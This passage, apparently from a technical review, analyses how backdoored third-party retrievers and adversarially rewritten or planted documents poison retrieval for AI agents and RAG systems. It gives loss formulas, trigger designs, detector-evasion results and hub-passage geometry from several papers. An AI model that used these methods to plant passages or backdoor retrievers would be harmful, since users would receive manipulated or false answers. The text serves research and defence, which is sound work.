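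The evaluation used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA and scored answers by F1, the word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In the evidence-suppression attack, F1 on clean questions stayed within 1.92 points of the original retriever's, and the largest change was an improvement. On questions with the trigger, F1 was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower than on clean questions with the same checkpoint. The drop was larger on HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine evidence from several documents.

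Users can also set off the attack without knowing it. In each set, Xu and colleagues tested 90 unaltered questions that already contained the common noun. The backdoored retrievers scored 13.9 to 34.7 F1 points lower on these than the original retrievers did.

For the persistent-document attack, Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, which is irrelevant to most of the questions. Even though the agent changed its queries, the article appeared among the three results in every round for 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions and ranked first in more than 99.7% of rounds. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. In one published example, the agent identified the American president's transport helicopter as Leonardo da Vinci, whom the article mentions.

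This attack is easier to notice than the evidence-suppression attack. On clean questions, F1 fell by up to 2.37 points, and the cathedral document appeared in 1.8% to 2.7% of searches, although the original retrievers never returned it. A document more similar to the other results would be harder to notice.

Training to prolong the search also worked. At the highest of three strengths, the average number of rounds rose from 2.23 to 3.97 on HotpotQA (78%) and from 1.52 to 2.85 on TriviaQA (88%). The agent accumulated 81% to 87% more text and took 80% to 126% longer to answer, which made it more expensive to run, and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. At the lowest strength, the number of rounds rose by only 16% to 25%. No run reached the limit of 100 rounds, and at most 6 in 1,000 exceeded the agent's text limit.

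Poor evidence alone may cause part of the extra searching. The cathedral attack had no term for search length, yet it raised the average number of rounds by about 35% to 60%. The separate stopping model therefore probably accounts for only some of the increase at the highest strength, though its exact share can't be calculated because the two experiments differ in too many ways.

### How realistic the supplier's route is

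Organisations can choose from many third-party retrievers. Dai and colleagues report that BGE-M3 alone has more than 355 fine-tuned and 67 compressed versions on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A Korean adaptation had over 85,000 downloads and a compressed version over 12,000. They also cite an analysis in which text encoders account for more than 45% of the site's model downloads. Nothing in the paper suggests that any of these versions is malicious. Developers have good reasons to use them, such as better coverage of a language or lower hardware costs, and a dishonest supplier could offer the same advantages.

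These numbers do not show how many working systems depend on an unknown supplier. One organisation may download the same file many times, and many downloads never lead to a deployed product. Liu and colleagues cite 4,463 public GitHub repositories under the topic of RAG in June 2026, but this is weaker evidence still because it shows how popular the technique is, not where those projects get their retrievers.

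Existing precautions don't address this threat. A file format such as safetensors prevents a model file from carrying hidden code, but its weights can still make the retriever favour a passage. Standard benchmarks mostly contain clean queries, on which several of these retrievers performed as well as untampered ones. Xu and colleagues report that a supplier can process a backdoored retriever so that several common detectors are worse at separating triggered queries from ordinary ones, while the attack still works.

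This method of distribution has a precedent in a 2023 demonstration by the security company Mithril Security, which placed an edited language model on Hugging Face to show that it could spread false information. That model was a text generator rather than a retriever. None of the attack papers discussed here reports a backdoored retriever found outside research. Xu and colleagues call the retriever supply chain "already exploitable in practice", which is a claim that attacks are possible, not that one has occurred. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, since a victim who noticed a bad answer would have little reason to suspect the retriever's weights.

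Several of the attacks are limited because they need suitable documents. Clop and Teglia's document with instructions and Dai and colleagues' planted texts have to get into the adopter's collection, which a supplier of weights does not normally control. A company that searches only its own manuals would be hard to attack this way. Liu and colleagues allow for passages already in the collection, but their main experiments used malicious ones. Xu and colleagues' attacks only require knowing what the collection contains, so they are most plausible against systems that search Wikipedia, scientific papers or other public texts. A supplier can download the same texts, choose a document and test the attack before publishing the checkpoint.

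## Documents rewritten with a contrastive loss against a fixed retriever

An attacker who cannot change a retriever's training pairs or weights can still apply a contrastive loss to the text of their own document. The attacker finds wording changes that lower the loss, makes them, and waits for the search system to index the new version. This requires little access, because anyone who runs a web page can edit it.

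### Changing text instead of weights

Training and rewriting both start by using the gradient of the loss to find the direction in which each score, and then each vector, should change. Training continues the calculation back to the weights, so every text's vector shifts a little. Rewriting holds the weights constant and continues the calculation back to the words of one document, so only that document's vector moves. Because the vectors of the queries and the other documents don't change, the score that the document has to beat stays the same.

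Rewriting one document barely disrupts ordinary search, because the document can displace at most one result per query. The attacker therefore hardly needs the extra loss term or repair stage that the supplier of a tampered checkpoint needed. But he cannot lower a competitor's score or move a query towards his document, and he can only reach vectors that some text produces. If the operator switches to another retriever, the document gets a new vector and may drop out of the results.

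Text is also harder to adjust than a weight. A weight can rise by 0.001, but "help" can only become another word. Inside the encoder, each word starts out as a vector $e_i$, and the gradient $g_i=\partial L/\partial e_i$ gives the direction in which that vector should move. There is usually no word at the place it points to. Attackers therefore estimate what each available replacement $e'$ would do to the loss:

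$$\Delta L\approx g_i^{\top}(e'-e_i)$$

Suppose the passage with the false support address contains the word "help", and the gradient at this word is (−2, 1). Replacing it with "support" would shift the word's vector by (0.3, 0.1), for an estimated change in loss of −0.5. Replacing it with "aid" would shift it by (0.1, 0.4), for an estimated change of +0.2. The attacker would try "support" first. The estimate is only reliable for small shifts, and replacing a word causes a large shift, so attackers often encode the rewritten text again to check the loss. Many attacks on retrievers take this estimate from HotFlip, an older method for fooling text classifiers.

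### A surrogate trained on ranked lists

Calculating $g_i$ requires the retriever's weights, which most search engine operators keep private. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got round this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* by training a surrogate model to imitate the hidden retriever and calculating the gradients on the surrogate. They call their attack MCARA, for multi-view contrastive adversarial retrieval attack.

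The attack targeted a pipeline of two models. A dense retriever, coCondenser, selected 100 documents or 1,000 passages, and a second model, PROP, ranked them. The attacker could send queries and read the final ranking, but received no scores or vectors.

To build the surrogate, they sent the pipeline a set of queries and turned each ranked list into a training example. The first result $d_1$ became the positive, the rest of the list became hard negatives, and the results of other queries became random negatives. In the usual softmax form, the loss for a query is

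$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d_1)}}{e^{s(q,d_1)}+\sum_{j=2}^{K}e^{s(q,d_j)}+\sum_{d'}e^{s(q,d')}}$$

where $K$ is the length of the list and $d'$ runs over the other queries' results. This is nearly the DPR recipe, with the victim's ranking in place of human judgements. A relevant document in second place counts as a wrong answer, which would be a mistake in ordinary training but suits an attacker who wants to copy the ranking, errors included.

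The surrogate, a plain BERT dual encoder, searched almost as well as coCondenser, the retriever it imitated, with an MRR@10 of 0.369 on MS MARCO passages against 0.398. Its gradients were also almost as effective for the attack, which similar search quality does not guarantee. When Liu and colleagues ran MCARA with the real retriever's gradients, 71.1% of the documents in their mixed test set entered the top 100, compared with 69.9% when they used the surrogate's. Hiding the weights therefore protected the retriever very little. The imitation was probably easier because both models were built on BERT and had learned from MS MARCO data.

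"Black box" applies only to the models here. The attacker reads 100 or 1,000 results per query, far more than a search page normally displays. MCARA also looks up the target document's neighbours in the collection, so the attacker needs a copy of the other documents. He could collect public web pages, but not a company's internal files.

### Attractors and repellers

MCARA starts from a query and a target document that ranks too low for it. It groups the query's current results with k-means clustering, which places each vector in the group with the nearest centre. For a question about the bad guy in The Lord of the Rings, one group might contain documents about the films' cast and another documents about the novels. The centres serve as attractors, with five for full documents and ten for short passages. MCARA draws an equal number of repellers from the documents outside the results that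 are closest to the target document, and it selects new repellers as the target document changes.

Pulling one vector towards five centres at once would move it towards their average, which may resemble none of them. MCARA therefore uses a small network to split the document's vector $w_d$ into several versions, or views, one for each attractor $v_i$. One part of the network's training loss is

$$\sum_i\left(\lVert w_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lVert w_i-w_d\rVert^2\right)$$

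Taken alone, the first part is smallest when each view $w_i$ lies halfway between the document and its attractor. The second part is meant to keep the views distinct, but the formula as printed rewards similarity between them. This may be a sign error in the paper.

The attack itself then uses a contrastive loss over the views:

$$L=-\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{w_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{e^{w_i\cdot v_i/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{w_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

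Here $u_j$ are the repellers and $\tau$ is 0.1. The formula uses the documents that the pipeline already returns in place of the query's own vector.

Next, MCARA calculates the gradient of this loss at every word in the document and selects the words with the largest gradients to replace, up to 50 in a document or 20 in a passage. It moves their vectors against the gradient in three steps and looks for synonyms close to the resulting vectors. Each synonym must occur in the query's current results, and the sentence containing it must score as fluent enough under GPT-2, an early language model.

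### Results on MS MARCO

Liu and colleagues used 500 queries and chose 30 target documents for each. Ten started just outside the top 100, ten at ranks 201 to 1,000, and ten further down. A mixed set contains ten of the 30 for each query. The table gives the percentage that entered the retriever's top 100 after rewriting. Query-word stuffing overwrites a stretch of the document with query words, making as many replacements as MCARA. PRADA is an older attack designed for re-ranking models.

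| Method | From ranks 101–200 | From ranks 201–1,000 | From beyond 1,000 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-word stuffing | 88.1 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 61.1 |
| PRADA | 74.7 | 43.1 | 33.0 | 50.9 |
| MCARA with a single view | 85.1 | 58.6 | 44.1 | 62.9 |
| MCARA | 92.3 | 66.5 | 50.2 | 69.9 |

Stuffing beats PRADA in every setting, although it needs no surrogate and no gradients. A re-ranker can compare individual words of the query and the document, whereas a dense retriever compares only their two vectors. Changes that raise a document's re-ranker score may leave its vector where it was, or move it away from the query's. After PRADA rewrote documents to raise their re-ranker scores, 38.6% of them dropped out of the retriever's top 100.

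MCARA's advantage over stuffing is largest for the hardest documents, at 14 points, and is only four points for documents just outside the top 100. On MS MARCO's short passages, where success meant entering the top 1,000, the success rate on the mixed set was 60.5% for MCARA and 52.0% for stuffing.

Ranking in the top 100 matters little in a RAG system that passes on only five results. MCARA brought 31.2% of the mixed documents into the retriever's top ten, compared with 27.1% for stuffing, but the re-ranker then moved most of the successful documents far back down.

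Stuffing is much easier to detect. The next table shows the percentage of rewritten documents a spam detector flagged at four thresholds, where a lower threshold is stricter.

| Method | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-word stuffing | 90.1 | 70.3 | 42.2 | 31.4 |
| MCARA without the fluency check | 55.0 | 31.6 | 17.5 | 11.2 |
| PRADA | 53.1 | 29.5 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| MCARA | 44.1 | 23.3 | 11.6 | 6.9 |

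At the strictest setting, the detector still flags 44% of MCARA's documents. Liu and colleagues give no rate for unaltered documents, so an operator cannot tell from these figures how many of them that setting would remove. Five human annotators judged 82% of a sample of 32 MCARA documents to be untouched, compared with 85% of the originals and 6% of the stuffed ones.

The paper also claims that MCARA preserves a document's meaning, but its tests cover only spam, grammar, fluency and whether readers suspect tampering, not whether the text still makes the same statements after 50 substitutions. That matters to an attacker with a message to spread, and it also determines whether the rewritten page has become a better answer to the query.

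### What the repelling documents add

To enter the top $k$, a document only has to outscore the $k$-th result. Documents outside the results play no part in that condition, so it is not obvious why an attack should push its target away from them. The gradient for one view suggests a reason:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1-P_i}{\tau}\,(v_i-\bar u)$$

$P_i$ is the attractor's softmax weight and $\bar u$ is the weighted average of the repellers. The repellers are the target's nearest neighbours, so $\bar u$ lies close to the document. The step therefore points roughly from the document's current position towards the attractor. Without the repellers, the step would point along $v_i$, and part of it would lengthen the document's vector instead of turning it.

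If a document lies at (1, 0) and both the attractor and the query lie at (0.6, 0.8), the cosine and the dot product of document and query are both 0.6. A step of length 0.2 along the attractor's direction raises the cosine to 0.71 and the dot product to 0.80. Adding a repeller at (1, 0) changes the direction of the step, and a step of the same length then raises the cosine to 0.74 but the dot product only to 0.69. A repeller therefore helps when the ranking depends only on direction, but hurts when length also counts. BERT rescales its output vectors, which keeps their lengths fairly similar, so direction probably matters more for a retriever like coCondenser. An actual rewrite can only approximate either step, because it has to use existing words.

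MCARA's ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't measure how much the repellers contribute, because all the variants keep them. The single-view variant contrasts the undivided document vector with the attractors and loses seven points on the mixed set. Another variant handles each view separately and loses six, and a third drops the fluency check. Deleting the repellers from the formula would make the fraction always equal 1 and the gradient vanish, so a fair test needs a different loss that only attracts.

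Two other explanations for MCARA's success remain open. Its vocabulary may account for part of its lead over PRADA, because earlier attacks did not restrict their synonyms to words from the current results. The paper also does not test the simplest alternative to clusters and views, which would be to pull the document straight towards the query's vector on the surrogate. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that splitting the vector helps, and that without the split the contrastive loss does about as well as stuffing on the mixed set. On passages, the single-view variant does slightly worse than stuffing (51.0% against 52.0%).

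### Passages that appear only for triggered queries

A contrastive loss has a clearer purpose when the attacker wants a passage to stay out of the results for most queries. In *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker knows the retriever's weights, leaves them unchanged, and adds passages that should appear only for queries on a chosen subject, such as a politician or a company. The trigger is an ordinary name or phrase that people interested in the subject would type anyway.

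Their loss reverses the usual roles. In training, one query faces several passages. Here, one passage $p$ faces several queries, with the triggered query as the positive and queries without the trigger as negatives. If $q\oplus t$ is the query $q$ with the trigger $t$ added, the loss is the average over many queries of

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q\oplus t,\,p)}}{e^{s(q\oplus t,\,p)}+\sum_i e^{s(q_i,\,p)}}$$

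A passage optimized only for similarity to triggered queries may also be retrieved for clean ones. Suppose clean queries have vectors near (1, 0), the trigger moves them to (1, 0.5), and a passage vector of length 1 needs a score of 0.8 to be retrieved. The passage most similar to the triggered queries, at (0.89, 0.45), scores 1.12 with them and 0.89 with clean queries, so it is retrieved for both. Most of its score comes from the component that all the queries share. A passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.0 with triggered queries and 0.6 with clean ones, so it is retrieved only when the trigger is present. The negatives in the loss cancel the shared component and leave the difference that the trigger makes.

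Minimizing the loss can also fail to get the passage retrieved. In the example, the loss is lowest at (0, 1), where the passage scores 0.5 with triggered queries and 0 with clean ones. This is the largest possible gap, but no query retrieves the passage. The loss only compares the passage's scores across queries and leaves out the competing passages that a retriever would rank it against. An attacker therefore also has to check the actual rankings.

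Xue and colleagues start the optimised text as a row of blanks and fill it in by repeatedly choosing a position and using the gradient to estimate the best replacement. *Phantom* (2024), which has a similar objective, first tried simply writing the trigger many times, but the passage never entered the top results.

The next table gives the percentage of triggered queries that returned at least one planted passage in the top ten. The last column gives the highest percentage for clean queries on any of the three question sets.

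| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD | Clean queries, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9 | 99.1 | 100 | 0.54 |
| DPR | 16.9 | 35.7 | 42.9 | 0.29 |
| ANCE | 74.9 | 29.6 | 81.5 | 0.35 |

The attack separates triggered from clean queries well on all three retrievers, but it is reliable only against Contriever. DPR was trained on Natural Questions and ANCE on MS MARCO, and the attack was least successful against each on its own training dataset. Each retriever may find better matches there, which would give a planted passage stronger competitors, but two models are too few to establish this. In these tests, Xue and colleagues inserted political terms at random places in unrelated questions, so the queries were not ones people would naturally ask.

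A subject usually has many trigger words, and their effects on a query's vector differ too much for one passage to match them all. When the attack optimised its passages for all of a subject's trigger words together, ten passages were retrieved for 29.6% of triggered queries, and even 200 were retrieved for only about 72%. Xue and colleagues therefore optimised a passage for each trigger, clustered similar passages, and then optimised one passage for each cluster. Ten of these merged passages were retrieved for 98.2% of triggered queries.

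According to the paper's abstract, these ten passages make up 0.04% of the collection. That fits SQuAD, which has 23,215 passages. But the 98.2% figure matches the top-1 result on Natural Questions, where ten passages would be about 0.0004% of the 2.6 million, a much smaller share than the abstract suggests.

The retrieved passages also changed the answers. In one test, the attacker attached optimised text to genuine but one-sided news reports about Donald Trump, and the share of GPT-4's answers about him that were negative rose from 0.22% to 72%. The attacker here only has to select true statements, so a fact-checker would find nothing false in the passages.

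### Attacks on chosen queries since 2025

A planted document has to suit the retriever and the language model at the same time, and a word that helps with one can hurt with the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, combine the gradients of both models when they choose each replacement:

$$G=(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{language model}}+\alpha\,G_{\text{retriever}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ changes during optimisation, depending on how securely the document ranks among its competitors. The two models split text into different units, so the method translates the retriever's gradient into the language model's vocabulary and then aligns the two character by character. Wang and colleagues report success rates 5% higher on average than those of earlier attacks, and up to 25% higher. Optimising text without a joint objective therefore already gave most of the possible gain. The attacker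 needs the weights of both models, although documents prepared on one language model succeeded up to 57% of the time on others.

Other work reduces what the attacker has to know. *SentAttack* (2026) moves from single words to whole sentences and uses the same retriever and re-ranker as MCARA, but its attacker sees a list of typically ten results. CRAFT, by Bigdeli and colleagues, needs no surrogate. It has a language model write sentences for a document, inserts them at several positions, and records how the victim's ranking changes. It then trains the language model on the sentences that worked. The trained model writes a promoting sentence in one attempt, without querying the victim again. CRAFT mainly targets re-rankers, but Bigdeli and colleagues report that it also works on rankers that compare embeddings.

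| Attack | What the attacker observes | What he writes |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | The retriever's weights | A passage with an optimised opening |
| Wang and colleagues | The weights of the retriever and the language model | A document with an optimised stretch of text |
| Liu and colleagues | Final rankings of 100 or 1,000 results | Up to 50 synonyms in an existing document |
| *SentAttack* | Final rankings of about ten results | Changes to sentences in an existing document |
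| Bigdeli and colleagues | Rankings, while preparing the training data | New sentences in an existing document |
| Chang and colleagues | Embeddings from a public interface | A short prefix before any text |

Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their embedding models through an API that returns a vector for any text sent to it. Chang and colleagues show that this access is enough to get a text into the top five results for a query. They add a prefix of ten word pieces to the text, chosen to maximise the text's cosine similarity to that one query, with no repelling term. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every word piece at each of the ten positions. In each round it draws 5,000 prefixes, obtains their embeddings, keeps the 20% with the highest similarity, and makes their word pieces more likely in the next round. The full search takes 30 rounds, or 150,000 embeddings, and costs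 about $0.21 per query on an OpenAI model and at most $0.76 on Alibaba's.

The near-perfect retrieval rates of this attack show that a document does not need repellers to reach the top results for one known query. They are weaker evidence about whether repellers would have helped MCARA, because MCARA may only swap synonyms in an existing text and cannot freely compose a meaningless prefix.

The remaining failures fit the condition for entering the top $k$. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A query with many good answers is thus harder to attack. The size of the collection, whether 50,000 documents or 8 million, made no visible difference.

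The attacker also has to know which model the victim uses, or guess well. A prefix that Chang and colleagues optimised on the smallest Qwen3 model put the text in the top five for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model. Prefixes made on OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the models tested. Bigdeli and colleagues criticise surrogate attacks for the same dependence on a close match. MCARA lost only about one point by using a surrogate, but that surrogate was trained on the victim model's rankings, while Chang and colleagues' substitutes used no output from the model under attack.

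## Single passages that rank for many queries

Attacks on chosen queries need separate text for each query or trigger. To reach everyone who asks about a subject, or everyone who uses a search engine, an attacker needs a few passages that each rank for many queries. In vector spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few items, called hubs, have vectors close to those of an unusually large number of others, including many unrelated items. Natural hubs are ordinary items that are hubs by chance, while adversarial hubs are items that someone has written or altered for this purpose.

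In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) compared natural hubs with deliberately altered ones in a system that finds images from captions. The test used 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, five per image, so a perfect system would rank each image first for five captions. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while a single image that the researchers had altered ranked first for more than 21,000.

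### Where a hub has to lie

Suppose that an attacker has $n$ queries with vectors $q_1,\dots,q_n$, and that all vectors have length 1, so that the dot product equals the cosine. The mean similarity between a passage $p$ and the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{\top}p=\bar q^{\top}p,\qquad \bar q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

The attacker therefore only has to consider one vector, the average query $\bar q$. A dot product with a fixed vector is largest when the other vector points the same way, so the best passage points along $\bar q$, and its mean similarity to the queries equals the length of $\bar q$. Squaring that length gives the average of all the cosines between pairs of queries:

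$$\lVert\bar q\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}q_i^{\top}q_j=\frac{1}{n}+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average cosine between two different queries, and the term $1/n$ comes from each query's cosine of 1 with itself. As the number of queries grows, that term approaches zero and the best possible mean similarity tends to $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

A single passage can target one topic more easily than all queries at once. If the queries concern one narrow topic and have an average cosine of 0.64, a passage can reach a mean similarity of 0.8. If they are a mixture with an average cosine of 0.04, no passage can exceed 0.2. The passage with the false support address had to beat 0.61 to enter the top five. With cutoffs around that level, the topic passage would enter the top five for most of its queries, while the passage for mixed queries would do so for almost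 none.

An attacker also needs fewer sample queries when the topic is narrow. For a new query from the same source, the expected similarity is $\gamma/\lVert\bar q\rVert$, which is lower than the similarity on the attacker's own sample.

| Queries | Size of the attacker's sample | Mean similarity on the sample | Expected similarity for new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow topic ($\gamma$ = 0.64) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
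| Narrow topic ($\gamma$ = 0.64) | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mixed queries ($\gamma$ = 0.04) | 10 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Mixed queries ($\gamma$ = 0.04) | 100 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Ten queries on the same topic are almost enough to find the topic's centre. If the ten queries cover mixed topics, the resulting passage matches them moderately well but matches new queries badly.

The attacker wants a passage to beat the cutoff for as many queries as possible, and a high mean similarity is only a substitute for that. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) starts from the number of queries for which the passage beats the cutoff, but replaces it with the mean because the cutoffs depend on a collection the attacker may be unable to read, and because a count gives no usable gradient. The substitution can fail if the queries fall into separate groups. If half the queries lie at (1, 0), the other half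 at (0, 1), and the cutoff is 0.75, the passage with the highest mean similarity points halfway between them, scores 0.71 with every query, and appears in no results. A passage at (1, 0) has a lower mean but appears for half the queries, and two passages, one for each group, cover all of them.

Attackers with several passages therefore group the queries first and write one passage per group. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best set of passages is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They use k-means instead, which suits the purpose. With vectors of length 1, minimising the squared distances to the group averages is the same as maximising

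$$\sum_{g}n_g\,\lVert\bar q_g\rVert^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of queries in group $g$ and $\bar q_g$ is their average. Each term contains the square of the best mean similarity that one passage can reach in its group.

This geometry applies to cosine similarity. With raw dot products, an attacker can also lengthen the passage's vector, which raises its score for every query whose vector is less than 90 degrees from it.

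### From an average vector to a text

An attacker who can only submit text needs text that produces a vector at the right place. Zhong and colleagues were the first to write passages for a broad set of unseen queries. Their objective is the mean dot product from the derivation above, and they search for the words with HotFlip, the gradient estimate that MCARA and other attacks on chosen queries also use.

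The search starts from a random passage of 50 word pieces. At each step, it picks a random position and uses the gradient to estimate how much each word piece in the vocabulary would raise the passage's mean similarity to the queries if placed there. It then tries the most promising word pieces and keeps the best one if it raises the similarity. After 5,000 steps, the passage is gibberish, but its embedding is much closer to those of the queries. To write several passages, Zhong and colleagues group the training queries with k-means and repeat the search for each group.

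Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. For both studies, the table gives the percentage of unseen questions from Natural Questions with a planted passage in the top 20, in a collection of about 2.7 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage, 2023 | 1 passage, 2025 | 50 passages, 2023 | 50 passages, 2025 |
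|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several question sets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

On DPR and ANCE, a single planted passage is retrieved for almost none of the questions in a mixed set, as the geometry would suggest. The attack succeeds only with a separate passage for each group of questions. When Zhong and colleagues planted 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, at least half of the questions retrieved one of them on every retriever. Contriever is unusually vulnerable, so a result on Contriever alone is weak evidence about other models.

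The results differ most for the fine-tuned Contriever, where Li and colleagues found that one passage worked on 48.4% of questions, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. They suspect a typing error in the original and received no answer when they asked. One such error cannot fully explain the difference, because all six of their figures for this retriever are higher than the originals, across both question sets and all numbers of passages. On MS MARCO, for example, 50 passages reached 95.3% instead of 34.9%. Their MS MARCO results are also less precise than they look. Every single-run figure on that dataset corresponds to a whole number of queries out of 43, which suggests a far smaller test set than the 6,980 queries their paper lists.

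Li and colleagues also cut the search time for one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The original code calculates a gradient for each query in a batch, while theirs calculates one gradient for the batch's average vector. For dot products the two methods are equivalent, by the identity at the start of the derivation. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, the faster version scored higher than the rerun of the original code, or no more than a fraction of a point lower, on four of the five retrievers. It reached 43.4% on ANCE. With only one passage, its results varied widely between runs.

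Passages from this kind of search remain effective on new questions, but not on other retrievers. Zhong and colleagues generated 50 passages for Contriever using Natural Questions and planted them in other collections. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from Quora, but only 69.6% of queries in a collection of arguments. When the researchers tried passages on a different retriever, the success rate fell below 0.5%, even between the two versions of Contriever. BM25 never returned them, because they share too few words with any one question.

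Requiring a passage to carry a message makes the search harder. Zhong and colleagues fixed the start of each passage to a sentence about a conspiracy theory and let the search choose only the rest. One such passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of questions, compared with 84.2% for a passage of unconstrained gibberish. Ten such passages reached it for 59.6%, compared with 98.1% for ten unconstrained ones. These figures are also for Contriever, so including a message could make the attack impractical on other models.

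### Copying a central document

Unlike the attacks above, the one in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) needs no sample queries. It starts from a document that already ranks well and searches for a text with nearly the same vector but few of the same words.

A retriever's encoder produces a vector for each word piece before it reduces them to one embedding for the document. Li, Lupart and colleagues train a reconstruction model that recovers the words from these vectors. They then train a small network that shifts the vectors of one document, and the reconstruction model turns the shifted vectors back into words. The small network minimises

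$$L=L_{\text{distance}}-\min(L_{\text{words}},\lambda)$$

where $L_{\text{distance}}$ is the mean squared distance between the original and shifted vectors, and $L_{\text{words}}$ grows as the original words become less likely in the output. The cap $\lambda$, normally 5, stops the network from lowering the loss without limit by making the words ever less likely. Because the search moves vectors and not individual words, it can use ordinary gradient steps on the whole document at once. It takes less than two minutes per document, a quarter of the time of the fastest HotFlip version.

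To affect many queries, Li, Lupart and colleagues use the most central documents in the collection as templates, hypothesizing that these natural hubs rank for many queries. This limits the method's reach, because a text with the same vector as a natural hub ranks for roughly the same queries as that hub, and natural hubs reach far fewer queries than a passage placed at the best position could. The method also does not deliver a message for the attacker. It is meant to degrade search by filling the results with useless text, not to promote a target passage.

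### One topic or every query

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack GASLITE keeps the average query as its target but searches for words more thoroughly than HotFlip. It averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered versions of the text, changes up to 20 positions in each round, and tests 128 candidates for each position. It also discards any candidate that, once converted into plain text, the retriever would split into different word pieces from those the attacker optimised. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this mismatch had considerably weakened the earlier HotFlip attack.

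They put a fixed message at the start of each passage, followed by 100 optimised word pieces, and planted the passages among 8.8 million from MS MARCO. Across nine retrievers, the results follow the spread of the targeted queries:

| Target | Planted passages | Queries with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers, always in first place |
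| Unseen queries on one topic | 10 | More than 50% on six of the nine, averaged over eight topics |
| Unseen queries of every kind | 100 | 5% to 20% on most |

When the attack targeted specific topics, the attacker had half of the relevant queries and the researchers tested on the other half. When it targeted queries of every kind, the attacker had 25,000 training queries, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the poor result. Even ten times as many passages did not make up for the greater variety of queries.

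Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how successful the attack would be if the passages' vectors lay exactly on the group averages, to find out how much the choice of words limits it. When targeting topics, GASLITE achieved most of that ideal success on every retriever. A better search for words could therefore make up only part of the shortfall, while more passages would cover more of the query space.

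Their tests on working applications suggest that topic passages still work outside the setting the attacker prepared them for. They took ten passages that disparage Harry Potter, written for MS MARCO queries, and hid them at random places in the first of the seven novels. They loaded all seven books into OpenWebUI, a chat program that searches a user's documents. The program split the books by its own rules, which often joined a planted passage to ordinary text. For 13 of 20 questions about the character, a planted passage reached the top three results, and seven answers turned negative. The same message without the optimised words reached the top three for one question and changed no answers.

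In another test, advertisements for an invented phone brand competed with 200 additional passages praising real brands. Ten copies of the plain advertisement never appeared in the top ten results. Ten optimised versions appeared there for 76.2% of unseen queries about buying a phone. Passages mentioning the iPhone appeared about as often, and the collection has about 115,000 of them. The iPhone's share of queries fell only from 77.5% to 75%, so an operator watching the established brands would have noticed little.

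This approach needed the retriever's weights until June 2026, when Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) removed that requirement with *TROPT*, a software framework for methods that optimise text against a model. They again planted ten passages among 8 million and targeted queries about Harry Potter, using 61 queries to build the attack and 62 others to test it. They used GASLITE against the open model E5. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are secret, they used a random search that others had developed to make chatbots break their safety rules. The search changes part of the text at random, requests the new embedding, and keeps the change if it brings the text closer to the average query.

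The planted passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the test queries on the two models. The test used only 62 queries, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and it covered a single topic. Chang and colleagues had already placed texts in the top five on an OpenAI model using only its embeddings, but each prefix targeted one query that they knew in advance. The new attack works on queries that the attacker has not seen, so keeping a model's weights secret also gives less protection against attacks on a whole topic.

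*TROPT* also gives evidence that the average query is a good target. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 14 search methods on eight topics against four embedding models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 Embedding. They ranked the methods first by how close they brought a passage to the average query, and then by how often the passage reached the top ten for unseen queries. The two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.95). The best methods were variants of chatbot attacks that few researchers had tried on retrievers, so older results with HotFlip probably understate what an attacker can do now.

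### Hubs made from images and bare vectors

An attacker can get closer to the ideal position by adjusting something finer than words. Zhang and colleagues start with any image, such as an advertisement, and change its pixels' brightness values by at most 16 on the usual 0–255 scale, which leaves the picture recognisable to viewers. They try to increase the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the average embedding of a sample of captions. Ordinary gradient steps can do this directly because brightness values are nearly continuous.

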